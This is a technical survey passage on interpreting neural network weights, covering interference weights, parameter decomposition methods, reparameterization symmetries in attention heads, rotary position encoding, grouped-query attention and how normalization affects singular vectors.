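*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) studies such weights as a problem for reading a network's mechanisms from its parameters. Interference weights do connect features, and may be one cause of adversarial examples (inputs with small changes that fool a network). But they are a by-product of compression and don't help the network do its task. A list of every connection in WᵀW would therefore include many that serve no purpose.

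The SVD makes this worse, because a single term can contain more interference than the whole matrix. In the equal-length pentagon, the term of WᵀW from u₁ = (1, 0) has a weight of 0.65 between features 3 and 4. The other term contributes −0.35, which brings the total to the true value of 0.31. The first term alone therefore makes the connection look about twice as strong as it is.

Olah and colleagues discuss two ways to separate real weights from interference. One compares each weight with the value it would have if the network had no superposition. The other deletes each weight and measures how much the network's error rises.

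They applied the second test to a toy model with 100 features in 20 dimensions, where each feature was active 2% of the time. They stopped training early because that better matched patterns from a real language model. The real weights, from each feature to itself, were clearly positive both in this model and in a second copy trained from a different random start, but the interference weights in the two copies were unrelated.

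In that model every ideal weight is either 1 or 0, so a simple size threshold would remove much of the interference. The problem was harder in a small language model from earlier work, where the real and interference weights overlapped in size for a feature that detected base64 (a way of encoding data as text). To reproduce this overlap, Olah and colleagues trained a second toy model to compute ReLU(Ax + v) instead of copying its input. It had 128 features in 16 dimensions, and A was a sparse matrix whose nonzero entries were random numbers between 0 and 1. Some real weights were therefore small, while compression could produce sizeable interference between features that A did not connect. A threshold low enough to keep the small real weights would also keep some of the interference.

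To produce the overlap, they had to search for settings in which two training runs gave comparable but not identical results, and they found none where the pattern survived training to convergence. They ask readers to treat the note like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, with "significant caveats and low confidence throughout". The pentagon's interference weights follow from geometry alone, but it is unknown how common the overlapping kind is in large language models.

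### More pieces than the rank

The pentagon has an obvious alternative to its SVD. Let eᵢ be the input axis of feature i, and wᵢ the i-th column of W. Then

W = w₁e₁ᵀ + w₂e₂ᵀ + w₃e₃ᵀ + w₄e₄ᵀ + w₅e₅ᵀ

Each of these five rank-one terms reads one feature and writes that feature's direction. When only one feature is active, the network needs only that feature's term to give nearly the same output. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) treat the five terms as the toy model's true mechanisms. They note that the SVD could not find these terms "even in principle", because W has only rank two.

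Without the rank limit and the orthogonality requirement, however, infinitely many sums are possible. Parameter decomposition is a family of methods that choose among them by their effect on the network's output. Braun and colleagues began it with attribution-based parameter decomposition, which trains a set of components to meet three goals:

- The components add up to the original weights.
- On any one input, as few components as possible are enough to reproduce the output.
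- Each component has low rank and involves few layers.

The second goal favours the columns. The SVD has fewer terms in total, but the columns describe each input in fewer terms on average. If one feature of the pentagon is active at a time, the column decomposition needs one term for each input. With u₁ = (1, 0) and u₂ = (0, 1), the SVD needs one term for feature 1 but both terms for each of the other four features, an average of 1.8. Most other choices of singular vectors need both terms for every input.

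During training, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output on a given input. It then runs the network with only the most influential components and adjusts them to bring the output closer to the original network's. It also penalizes the singular values within each component to keep its rank low. A component can include weights from several matrices, so the method can also describe mechanisms that span layers.

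Braun and colleagues recovered the directions of the pentagon's columns almost exactly, but the components were about 10% too short. They attribute the shortfall to a conflict between the goals, since the penalty on singular values shrinks the weights. Training the five-feature model was also brittle and needed a special adjustment.

Their other main example was a network that learned 100 functions of the form x + ReLU(x) with only 50 neurons. The method found a component for each function, even though the functions shared neurons. As a causal test, they deleted half the components at random. The output changed little when they spared the components for the active inputs, and much more when they deleted those too. The separation was incomplete, since a few components partly handled a second function.

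### Deleting pieces at random

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced the gradient estimates with actual deletions. Their method writes each matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces UVᵀ, again allowing more pieces than the rank. A small auxiliary network predicts a causal importance g between 0 and 1 for each piece on each input. The method then multiplies the piece by a random factor

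m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the piece stays as it is. If g is 0, the factor can take any value from 0 to 1, so the network has to tolerate any degree of deletion. Training adjusts the pieces and the predictions so that the output stays the same under these random factors, while a penalty pushes g towards 0. A piece can therefore keep a high importance only if the output depends on it.

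This worked better than the earlier method on the toy models of superposition. The table gives the average cosine similarity between the recovered and true columns, and the average ratio of their lengths:

| Method | Features / dimensions | Cosine similarity | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution-based | 5 / 2 | 0.998 | 0.893 |
| Attribution-based | 40 / 10 | 0.996 | 0.935 |
| Stochastic | 5 / 2 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
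| Stochastic | 40 / 10 | 1.000 | 1.010 |

For the pentagon, Bushnaq and colleagues ran the method with 20 pieces. Five of them became the five columns, and the other 15 shrank to almost nothing. The result held across random starts.

The paper doesn't compare its method directly with the SVD, but one of its experiments is relevant. Bushnaq and colleagues inserted a 2 × 2 identity matrix between the compression and restoration steps of the pentagon model. The method still found the five columns of W, and it split the identity matrix into two pieces. Any perpendicular pair of directions would have worked for this split, as in the SVD of an identity matrix. Because both pieces are important on almost every input, Bushnaq and colleagues treat them as parts of one rank-two component and don't interpret either one separately. They could not have grouped the pieces this way from the weights alone,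 which show only that the singular values are equal.

### From toy models to a language model

Random deletion tests typical combinations of pieces, and it can miss rare combinations that ruin the output. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, found such combinations when they applied the stochastic method at larger scale. Their new version, adversarial parameter decomposition, also searches for the deletions that do the most damage. It combines five training goals:

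1. The output stays the same under the most damaging deletions the search can find among pieces predicted to be unimportant.
2. It also stays the same under random deletions of those pieces.
3. Few pieces are important on any one input.
4. No piece is important on more inputs than it needs to be.
5. The pieces add up to nearly the original weights.

The fourth goal addresses a problem that singular vectors also have. In some earlier decompositions, a single piece took part in two unrelated computations, one when its response to the input was positive and the other when it was negative. If the penalty on each piece rises slightly faster than its frequency of use, splitting such a piece in two reduces the total penalty.

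Bushnaq and colleagues compare the method to an SVD with more terms than the rank, in which each term groups the parts of a matrix that have similar effects later in the network. The method addresses two weaknesses of the SVD because its decomposition depends on the inputs that occur and on the layers that use the matrix's output.

They applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The method allowed up to 38,912 pieces across 24 matrices, but only about 10,000 stayed in use, and an average of 205 were important at any one token. A full SVD would probably produce more than 10,000 terms, since the matrices have a combined rank of up to 18,432. Individual matrices may still have more pieces than their rank, but over the whole model, the gain comes from choosing different directions than SVD does and using few of them at a time.

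The pieces only partly reproduced the model's behavior. The original model had a prediction error (cross-entropy loss) of 2.71. With all the pieces switched on, the error was 2.72. With only the pieces predicted to be important on each input, it rose to 2.94, about what the original model had achieved after 12% of its training. The search for damaging deletions did more harm. After 20 steps, the output differed noticeably from the original, and after 160 steps it bore almost no relation to it. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that some fragility is acceptable, because such a search can exploit random interference that would never matter in practice, but they also say the decomposition should be more robust than it is.

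To measure interpretability, they showed a language model several texts on which a piece was important and one on which it was not, and asked it to find the odd one out. After they filtered out very small importance values, the pieces scored about as well as transcoders, auxiliary networks that imitate a layer using many rarely active features. Heap and colleagues showed with random networks that such scores are weak evidence on their own. The causal tests add more evidence. In one attention layer, for example, deleting a single query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in several heads, while deleting other query pieces had little effect. An SVD of one head's matrices could not have returned this piece, because it is shared between heads.

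Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the model by hand. They found a piece that was active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", and replaced its writing direction with the direction for the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. For comparison, they trained small low-rank weight changes to produce the same behaviour. With 10 training examples, the trained change had more side effects than the manual edit on text in general, though fewer on nearby tokens. With 947 examples, it had fewer side effects than the manual edit on both. They acknowledge that they picked a favourable example.

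In a more demanding test, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026, *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*) decomposed only the parts of a 12-layer model that complete two lines of Python code, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". They then took two pairs of pieces, each with one piece specific to numpy and one specific to pandas, and swapped the writing directions within each pair. The edited model completed numpy with "pd" and pandas with "np", including in ordinary code, and its predictions for most other text hardly changed.

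A swap is better evidence than a deletion because it works only if each piece connects the right reading direction to the right writing direction. A deletion tests only the subspace that the deleted terms span. Vigouroux and Sharkey did not train the method for this outcome, and they report that they tried only these two pairs. They did not run the same test on singular vectors, so the experiment is evidence for the pieces but does not measure how much better they are than singular vectors.

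### Cost and reproducibility

The main practical objection is that these methods need more memory and computation than SVD, which takes seconds on the same matrices of the 67-million-parameter language model. In the attribution-based method, each component could be as large as the whole network, so the memory needed could grow with the square of the number of parameters. Rank-one components avoid that problem, but the methods still need an auxiliary network to predict which components matter. For the language model, the stated dimensions of that auxiliary network imply about 540 million parameters, about eight times as many as the model itself.

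Vigouroux and Sharkey reduce the computation by explaining only selected inputs and leaving the rest of each matrix as one undivided remainder. Their method extracted the parts of the four-layer model that process CSS, the language for styling web pages, using about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition. It found 1,638 pieces, which on their own behaved much like the original model on CSS but performed poorly on other kinds of text. If a network has several redundant mechanisms for one task, however, the method might find only some of them and leave the others in the remainder.

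The results also depend on settings the analyst chooses. Braun and colleagues had to specify in advance how many components should be active, which an analyst would not normally know, and their method found the right answer only when this number was within a narrow range. The stochastic method replaces this number with the strength of the importance penalty. Too weak a penalty leaves several pieces active for one feature, and too strong a penalty spoils the reconstruction. The penalty is easier to tune, but the toy models that spread their computation over several layers still gave different results from different random starts.

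In the language model, the results depend substantially on the random start. Vigouroux and Sharkey report that when two full decompositions of the same model started from different random values, their best-matching pieces had average cosine similarities of only about 0.5. Unrelated vectors in 768 dimensions would have much lower similarities, so the two runs found related structure, but many individual pieces must have differed. The targeted decompositions agreed much more closely, especially in their reading directions.

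The SVD is more repeatable, since it returns the same vectors every time unless singular values are tied. But repeatable vectors can still mislead. In the pentagon with one longer column, every run returns the same false opposition between features 2 and 5.

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, question whether the adversarial method works on larger models. They applied it to one matrix in each of three models and used the same odd-one-out test, in which guessing scores 0.20. The pieces scored 0.37 in GPT-2 small, but only 0.20 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.22 in Qwen-3-8B. Raising the threshold for counting a piece as active did not help much in the larger models. They did their own training runs, each on a single matrix, so more tuning or a decomposition of the whole model might still give better results.

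Cao and colleagues attribute this to the fact that the weights alone don't determine which decomposition the network uses. Their method ties each rank-one piece to a feature in the network's activations. The piece switches on when the feature is active, and the active pieces together have to reproduce the matrix's output. The method scored 0.68, 0.62 and 0.57 on the three models. When they deleted pieces to change one chosen feature in Qwen-3-8B, the effect was 6.7 times as concentrated on that feature as when they deleted random pieces. For the adversarial method, the ratio was 0.9, slightly worse than random.

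To get this improvement, Cao and colleagues drop the requirement that the pieces add up to the original weights, and they no longer train the pieces to withstand arbitrary deletions. The resulting pieces describe what the matrix does to typical inputs, but may be less reliable for unusual ones.

### Output weights and shared weights

Two further objections concern what parameter decomposition can explain even when it runs well. One comes from the network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons. The stochastic method split the MLP's input matrix into 100 pieces, one for each function. It split the output matrix into 50 pieces that were all active together, effectively a single rank-50 block. The earlier attribution-based method had found about 100 separate output components. Bushnaq and colleagues think that result was an error caused by poorly chosen settings, but they had not been sure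 beforehand which answer was correct.

The single block arguably explains very little. The output matrix turns the activity of 50 neurons back into 100 results, and this is where it would be most useful to see how the network keeps the functions apart. But a network may really apply one linear map to everything at this stage, because reading out each result separately would add a lot of noise. Any finer split would then be the analyst's invention, like a choice of axes for the identity matrix. The experiment cannot settle this, because nobody designed the output matrix and its correct decomposition is disputed. Braun and colleagues also suspected that the network's solution depends less on sparse inputs than superposition should, so the network may not be a good example of superposition.

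The other objection is to the assumption that mechanisms add together. Olah and colleagues give a minimal example. Suppose a network has to double each of two features but has only one dimension for both. It can represent one feature as positive values and the other as negative values, so a single weight of 2 doubles both. If each feature had its own mechanism with a weight of 2, the weights would add up to 4, which is wrong. The shared weight looks more like the maximum of the two weights than their sum.

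When two features share a weight perfectly, one can call that weight a single mechanism that serves both. If the features overlap at some other angle, they share weights only in part and need different values. Olah and colleagues say that their 128-feature model is a case of this kind. Defenders of parameter decomposition reply that in the theoretical constructions worked out so far, the weights of overlapping circuits do add up to the weights of the network. It is unknown which description fits trained language models. If the sharing is often nonlinear, the SVD has the same problem as parameter decomposition, because both write a matrix as a sum.

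## Attention heads whose weights can change while their behaviour does not

In the pentagon example, one weight matrix could be split in many ways. Attention heads add a further ambiguity, because many different sets of weight matrices produce exactly the same behaviour. Decomposing the query matrix W_Q therefore gives the singular vectors of whichever version training happened to reach.

### One head, many weight matrices

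A head turns the stream xᵢ into a query W_Qxᵢ and the stream xⱼ into a key W_Kxⱼ. Both are short vectors in what we can call the head's own space, and their dot product is the attention score. Take any invertible matrix Λ that acts on this space and replace

W_Q → ΛW_Q, W_K → Λ⁻ᵀW_K

where Λ⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse. The new score is

xᵢᵀW_QᵀΛᵀΛ⁻ᵀW_Kxⱼ = xᵢᵀW_QᵀW_Kxⱼ

so every score stays the same on every input. Values and outputs have a matching freedom: for any invertible M, replacing W_V with MW_V and W_O with W_OM⁻¹ leaves W_O W_V as it was. Changes like these, which leave the network's outputs the same for every input, are reparameterizations.

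Here is a small case with Λ = diag(1, 4), the matrix with 1 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere:

| | W_Q | W_K | W_QᵀW_K | Leading singular vector of W_Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | diag(2, 1) | diag(1, 1) | diag(2, 1) | (1, 0) |
| After | diag(2, 4) | diag(1, 0.25) | diag(2, 1) | (0, 1) |

W_Q alone suggests that the head depends mainly on the first coordinate before the change and on the second after it, although the head computes the same function in both cases. Deleting the leading term of W_Q doesn't settle which coordinate matters more, because the remaining product is diag(0, 1) in the first version and diag(2, 0) in the second. Both deletions change the scores, but they remove different parts of the same function.

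The leading right singular vector of W_Q is the unit-length input that produces the longest query. But a query's length isn't meaningful by itself, because Λ can stretch the queries in any direction without changing the attention scores, as long as Λ⁻ᵀ shrinks the keys to match.

This freedom is small relative to the total number of weights. Van Nierop (2024), in *Transformer models are gauge invariant*, counts 1,473,409 redundant directions in the weights of the smallest GPT-2, or 1.3% of its parameters. The matrices Λ and M of its 144 heads account for 1,179,648 of them, and rotations of the whole residual stream, which also rotate the singular vectors, account for the rest. Yet a suitable Λ can turn the right singular vectors of W_Q into any set of perpendicular vectors that spans the same subspace.

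### Rotating the head's space and stretching it

How much damage Λ does depends on whether it is orthogonal, meaning a rotation or reflection. Write the SVD of the query matrix as W_Q = UΣVᵀ, where the columns of V are directions in the residual stream and the columns of U are directions in the head's own space. If Λ is orthogonal, then

ΛW_Q = (ΛU)ΣVᵀ

is already an SVD, and only the vectors inside the head's space have changed.

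A general Λ also stretches, so the columns of ΛU are usually no longer perpendicular. The SVD then has new singular vectors on both sides and new singular values, but the subspace of the stream spanned by the columns of V does not change. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* compares heads by these subspaces, so Λ has no effect on its results.

Each head has its own Λ, which makes comparisons between heads risky. Rotating one head's space and leaving another's alone can give their leading left singular vectors any cosine similarity from −1 to 1 without changing any output. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point to *Prism-Δ* (2026), which makes this kind of comparison and judges the result against random unit vectors in the head's space. A high similarity there could reflect a shared function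 or a choice of basis unrelated to function.

Stacking heads causes a related problem for singular vectors in the residual stream. Software usually stores the query matrices of all heads in a layer as one tall matrix, which is convenient to decompose. Suppose two heads each have a one-dimensional head space, and their queries read along (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), which are 53° apart. The leading right singular vector of the stacked matrix lies halfway between them. If we multiply the second head's query weights by 10 and divide its key weights by 10, the leading vector moves to within a degree of the second head's direction, but neither head behaves differently. Manvi and Tajreen decomposed Gemma-2's attention output matrix as a whole. That matrix also combines several heads, so its singular vectors depend in part on how each head divides its scale between values and outputs.

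### Why the products escape

Λ cancels in W_QᵀW_K and M cancels in W_O W_V, so the QK and OV matrices have the same singular vectors in every version of the head. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the two products as the canonical representation of a head when matching heads across separately trained networks.

*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) restates a 2025 theorem about two attention layers that compute the same function. If all the matrices have full rank and no two heads in a layer share a QK matrix, the layers can differ only in the order of their heads and in the Λ and M of each head. Almost all weights meet these conditions. The layer's function therefore determines its set of QK and OV matrices, but nothing more about their factors. The word clusters that Millidge and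 Black found in attention heads came from OV matrices, so the objection to analysing separate factors doesn't apply to them. However, the theorem takes the layer's input as given, and changes outside the layer, such as rescaling by normalization gains, can still alter the QK and OV matrices.

In models like GPT-2 that add constant vectors (biases) to the queries and keys, the QK matrix doesn't capture the whole attention score. The biases b_Q and b_K add three terms to the score, but two of them are the same for every position j and so cancel in the softmax. The remaining term, b_QᵀW_Kxⱼ, raises the score of certain tokens whatever the query is, and it doesn't depend on Λ as long as Λ acts on the biases too. The key bias therefore has no effect. *Multi-Head Self Attention Is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (Morrow, 2026) proves this and reports that the gradient for the key bias stayed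 at numerical zero throughout training. A full account of such a head needs the vector W_Kᵀb_Q as well as the singular vectors of the QK matrix.

### Rotary position encoding

GPT-2 adds position information to the stream before the first layer, which leaves the freedom in Λ intact. Most newer language models use rotary position encoding (RoPE) instead. RoPE groups the coordinates of the head's space into pairs, each of which forms a plane, and rotates every query and key in each plane by an angle proportional to its position in the text. The planes turn at different speeds. The score then depends on the relative distance τ = j − i:

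xᵢᵀW_QᵀR(τ)W_Kxⱼ

where R(τ) rotates each plane by τ times its speed. Such a head has one QK matrix for every distance, and their singular vectors can differ. Take a head with a single plane and W_Q = W_K = diag(2, 1). At distance zero, the matrix is diag(4, 1), and its leading singular vectors lie along the first axis. At a distance where the plane has made a quarter turn, the matrix has rows (0, −2) and (2, 0). Both singular values are then 2, so its singular vectors are arbitrary. Any claim that QK singular vectors match features, including the theorem of Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, has to specify which of these matrices it concerns.

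RoPE also removes most of the freedom in Λ. The cancellation now requires

ΛᵀR(τ)Λ⁻ᵀ = R(τ)

at every distance, and the earlier example fails this test. At a quarter turn, its two versions give matrices with rows (0, −2) and (1, 0) in one case and (0, −0.5) and (4, 0) in the other. Yao and colleagues and Morrow both work out which Λ still qualify. If the planes all turn at different speeds, Λ can only rotate each plane and scale it. That leaves two free numbers per plane, or 128 for a head dimension of 128, compared with 16,384 without RoPE.

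Tran and colleagues prove that, under conditions similar to those of the earlier theorem, the only other freedom is the order of the heads. They express the agreement of two layers on all inputs as an identity between sums of exponentials, and show that distinct heads cannot cancel one another in it. M can be chosen as freely as before, because R(τ) appears only between queries and keys.

Even with RoPE, the remaining freedom to change the weights can make singular vectors misleading. In a head with two planes, let W_Q = diag(2, 2, 1, 1) and Λ = diag(1, 1, 4, 4). This Λ scales each plane uniformly, so it is compatible with RoPE, but it moves the leading singular vectors of W_Q from the first plane to the second.

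However, RoPE also determines some directions that would be arbitrary without it. The two rows of W_Q that belong to one plane form a two-row matrix. A permitted Λ rotates these rows into each other and scales them equally, so the matrix's right singular vectors and the ratio of its singular values don't change. An analyst could therefore decompose W_Q plane by plane and get the same directions from every version of the head, but would need separate evidence that those directions track a mechanism.

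### Grouped-query attention

In grouped-query attention, several heads share one key matrix and one value matrix to save memory, but each keeps its own query and output matrices. For behaviour to stay the same, every head's query matrix has to cancel any change to the shared key matrix, so the whole group has a single Λ. The group also has a single M because its heads share a value matrix.

Morrow counts the redundant directions in the queries and keys of one layer of Llama 2 70B, which has 64 query heads in 8 groups and a head dimension of 128. If each head had a separate Λ, there would be 1,048,576. The heads in each group share keys, which reduces the number to 131,072, and the model's use of RoPE reduces it further to 8 × 128 = 1,024.

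Sharing makes comparisons between heads in the same group less arbitrary. If Λ is a rotation, it rotates the head-space vectors of all these heads in the same way, which preserves the angles between them. Scaling can still change these angles, and comparisons between groups are as arbitrary as before.

Grouping also creates a similarity between heads that an analyst could mistake for a finding. At any given distance, the key-side singular vectors of every full-rank QK matrix in the group span the subspace that the shared key matrix reads. The heads' key-side subspaces therefore overlap completely, whatever the heads have learned to do.

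### Properties of the weights and properties of the function

Yao and colleagues turn these observations into a general rule. If a reparameterization changes a quantity while the network computes the same function, that quantity is not a property of the function. The rule applies to angles and lengths in a head's own space. Multiplying all queries by c and dividing all keys by c changes their lengths but not the angles among the queries or among the keys. A Λ that stretches some directions more than others changes those angles too.

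Λ can change the right singular vectors of W_Q, even though they lie in the residual stream, where Λ leaves angles unchanged. The SVD chooses these vectors by the length of the queries they produce, and that length is measured in the head's space, where Λ acts.

One example from Yao and colleagues is KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding stored keys that have high cosine similarity to other keys. In the small example above, the keys (1, 0) and (1, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.71. After the change they become (1, 0) and (1, 0.25), with a similarity of 0.97, so KeyDiff could discard different keys in two copies of the same model. Yao and colleagues suggest instead measuring how much the attention score would change, on average over real queries, if one key replaced the other, a quantity in which Λ cancels. They dispute only the claim that the geometry of the keys explains why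 KeyDiff works well in practice.

Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, tested how this dependence can affect pruning. Some pruning methods rank heads by the size of their gradients and delete the lowest, and this ranking also changes when a head's queries and keys are rescaled in opposite directions. Kim rescaled the heads of an ELECTRA model trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and confirmed that its predictions stayed the same. Pruning then removed 22 heads from each version, 18 of which were the same in both. Afterwards, the original version had an accuracy of 50.92%, close to chance, and the rescaled version had 94.84%. This was the largest gap in 14 such tests, and Kim chose the scales, so the result doesn't show what usually happens.

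Yao and colleagues accept the objection that training returns one particular set of weights, whose geometry is a fact about the actual model. But they reply that this fact belongs to the weights together with the training procedure that produced them, and that researchers have to show it is stable across random starts and training runs before they attribute it to anything more general.

That reply may set the wrong test for someone who wants to explain a single model, since a mechanism in one network doesn't have to recur in others. But the objection has a more basic weakness. A mechanism has to affect behaviour, and the difference between two equivalent versions of W_Q doesn't. Even a basis that appeared in every training run could be an artifact of the optimizer.

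### Do trained models balance their factors?

A stronger defence of decomposing W_Q is that training may remove most of the freedom by itself. Call the factors balanced if W_QW_Qᵀ = W_KW_Kᵀ. The two matrices then have SVDs with the same U and Σ:

W_Q = UΣV_Qᵀ, W_K = UΣV_Kᵀ, so W_QᵀW_K = V_QΣ²V_Kᵀ

This is an SVD of the QK matrix, and its query-side vectors are the right singular vectors of W_Q. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024) proves a general form of this result. In the small example, the balanced version is W_Q = W_K = diag(√2, 1), and its leading vector matches that of the product. For full-rank factors, only an orthogonal Λ preserves balance. Such a Λ leaves the singular directions in the residual stream unchanged, but those in the head's own space remain arbitrary.

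The case for balance starts from gradient flow, an idealized form of training with infinitely small steps. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the QK matrix. By the chain rule, W_Q changes at the rate −W_KGᵀ and W_K at the rate −W_QG. Both W_QW_Qᵀ and W_KW_Kᵀ then change at the rate

−(W_KGᵀW_Qᵀ + W_QGW_Kᵀ)

so their difference never changes. Factors that start balanced stay balanced, as *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models* (2026) also derives. But random starting weights are not balanced, and gradient flow preserves that imbalance just as exactly.

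It does not determine the rest of Λ either. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (Nguyen and Montúfar, 2026) shows that two 2 × 2 matrices can change in four independent ways without changing their product, but gradient flow conserves only three independent quantities, with no separate one for the rotation.

Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, pushes them towards balance. Under gradient flow, it makes the imbalance fall exponentially. But language models are mostly trained with variants of Adam, which gives each weight its own step size. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) proves that unequal step sizes can make the imbalance drift.

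Experiments on small transformers have given mixed results on whether training reduces the imbalance. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a two-layer attention model on a memory task with AdamW, the version of Adam with weight decay. The imbalance fell towards zero, and it fell faster with stronger decay. Morrow trained a small language model on Shakespeare for 5,000 steps. Plain gradient descent kept the imbalance constant, and adding weight decay slowly reduced it. With AdamW, the imbalance drifted, most in the first layer.

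Training length may explain part of the disagreement. At Morrow's learning rate of 0.001 and decay strength of 0.1, weight decay shrinks W_QW_Qᵀ by about 0.02% per step. Over 5,000 steps, decay alone could remove at most 63% of the initial imbalance, while Adam kept adding more. Large models train for many more steps, so decay has more time to reduce the imbalance.

The most direct evidence from a large model is Kobayashi and colleagues' analysis of Llama 2 7B. In the first head of each layer, the squared length of each row of W_Q mostly matched that of the corresponding row of W_K. This comparison covers only the diagonals of W_QW_Qᵀ and W_KW_Kᵀ. For every head, they also compared the sum of the singular values of the QK matrix with half the sum of all squared weights in W_Q and W_K. The second quantity is never smaller than the first, and the two are equal only if the factors are balanced.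 They were nearly equal, so this model's factors are probably close to balanced.

Even when the two numbers in this test nearly agree, individual singular vectors may still be unreliable, because the test responds weakly to small imbalances. Suppose a balanced head has two directions, with singular values of 1.00 and 0.96 in W_Q. Scaling the second direction up by 10% in W_Q, and down by the same factor in W_K, changes the singular values of W_Q to 1.00 and 1.06. The second direction is now the leading singular vector, yet the two numbers in the test still agree to within 1%. Singular values this close together are common in the middle of a head's spectrum.

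Evidence from other models is less direct. Kim found that the paired matrices in eight public models differed in overall size by up to about 30%. This difference doesn't change the singular vectors of a single W_Q, but it does affect those of a stacked matrix. Low rank would be an indirect sign of balance, since weight decay on balanced factors acts as a penalty on the singular values of their product. Kobayashi and colleagues saw a noticeable drop in rank in a 125-million-parameter model at the common decay strength of 0.1. However, *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that the same strength left the attention matrices of OLMo-2-1B near full rank.

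The theory also predicts less for newer architectures. With RoPE, the factor R(τ) enters the rates above, so they are no longer equal. For each plane, gradient flow still conserves the difference between the total squared lengths of its rows in W_Q and in W_K, but it does not conserve the full matrix. Llama 2 7B uses RoPE, so its near-balance in queries and keys goes beyond what the theory predicts. In grouped-query attention without RoPE, the conserved quantity is the difference between W_KW_Kᵀ and the sum of W_QW_Qᵀ over all heads in the group. Even perfect balance of this kind would not make any single head's W_Q agree with its own QK matrix.

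One can also impose balance, as Morrow did every 200 steps of an AdamW run by computing the SVD of each head's QK matrix and splitting each singular value evenly between the two factors. The overall loss was no different. The same procedure would make W_Q safe to read in any finished model without RoPE or shared keys, but its first step already gives the analyst the singular vectors they need, which are those of the QK matrix.

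## Normalization, input data and the size of singular values

The products W_QᵀW_K and W_O W_V remove the arbitrary basis inside an attention head, but they still depend on the normalization step before the head. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, while Llama and many other recent models use a simpler version, RMSNorm. Both methods change which singular vectors an analyst gets and how much each matters.

### Gains and the matrices after them

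LayerNorm processes a vector in three steps:

1. It subtracts the mean of the coordinates from each coordinate (centring).
2. It divides the result by its size s, the square root of the average squared coordinate.
3. It multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, the gain, and adds a learned bias.

For x = (5, 1, 3, 3), LayerNorm subtracts the mean, 3, to get (2, −2, 0, 0). It then divides by the root mean square of the centred vector, √(8/4) or about 1.41, which gives (1.41, −1.41, 0, 0). RMSNorm skips the centring and usually has no bias term.

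Only the division is nonlinear. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, note that an analyst can fold the centring, gain and bias into neighbouring layers. To fold the gain, one multiplies each column of the next matrix by the gain of the matching coordinate. Take W = diag(2, 1) and a gain of (1, 4):

| | Gain | Next matrix | Leading right singular vector |
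|---|---|---|---|
| Gain kept apart | (1, 4) | diag(2, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Gain half folded | (1, 2) | diag(2, 2) | arbitrary |
| Gain folded | (1, 1) | diag(2, 4) | (0, 1) |

All three versions compute the same function, but their singular vectors differ because they describe different inputs. When the gain is kept separate, W acts on a vector that the gain has already stretched, so a singular vector v of W corresponds to the direction diag(1, 4)v in the normalized stream. Directions that are perpendicular in W's input may not be perpendicular in the normalized stream. Folding the gain into W is therefore better for comparing a reading direction with the directions that earlier layers write.

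A head's queries and keys come from the same normalized vector, so the gain enters the QK matrix twice. In the example, a QK matrix of diag(2, 1) becomes diag(2, 16).

Once the gains are folded, an RMSNorm model's output does not change if the whole residual stream is rotated along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it. Rotation preserves a vector's length, so RMSNorm still divides by the same number. *SliceGPT* (2024) uses this fact to compress language models.

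The gains have to be folded first, as *QuaRot* (2024) also specifies, because a gain stretches particular coordinates and the rotation would move other content onto them. LayerNorm needs one more step because its centring removes whatever lies along the direction (1, 1, …, 1), so it doesn't commute with rotations (*Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, 2026). Theus and colleagues write the centring as the matrix I − (1/D)11ᵀ, where D is the number of coordinates and 1 is the vector of ones. Multiplying this matrix into everything that writes to the stream turns LayerNorm into RMSNorm.

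This second kind of folding can also change the SVD. In GPT-2, every layer and the final unembedding read the stream through LayerNorm. A term that writes only along (1, 1, …, 1) therefore has no effect on the output, and folding removes it, even if it has the largest singular value in its matrix.

### Division by the vector's size

Normalization divides the stream by its size s, so the effect of one direction depends on all the others. Suppose a matrix reads the first coordinate of a two-dimensional stream under RMSNorm, where s is the root mean square of the coordinates. For x = (1, 1), s is 1 and the reading is 1. If another layer adds 6 to the second coordinate, the stream becomes (1, 7), s rises to 5, and the reading falls to 0.2, although the first coordinate is still 1.

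At a single token, however, s is one positive number. The matrix outputs Wx/s, so s scales every rank-one term by the same factor and leaves their relative contributions unchanged. Comparisons between tokens are less safe because s can vary a lot from one token to another. An attention score is divided by the values of s at both positions. The value at the attending position makes the head's attention sharper or more even, and the values at the other positions can change which of them gets the most attention. Baroni and colleagues found that in GPT-2 medium, the vector at the first token grew to a length of about 3,600, nearly ten times the typical length elsewhere.

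The usual workaround is to record s in a normal run and treat it as a constant. Baroni and colleagues measured the error this causes in GPT-2 small. They estimated each attention head's direct contribution to the score of the correct next token in two ways, first by holding s constant, then by subtracting the head's output from the final stream and recomputing s. The two estimates differed on average by 49% of the size of the effect. In such cases, token readings give the correct direction of a write but can be quite inaccurate about how much it changes the final scores.

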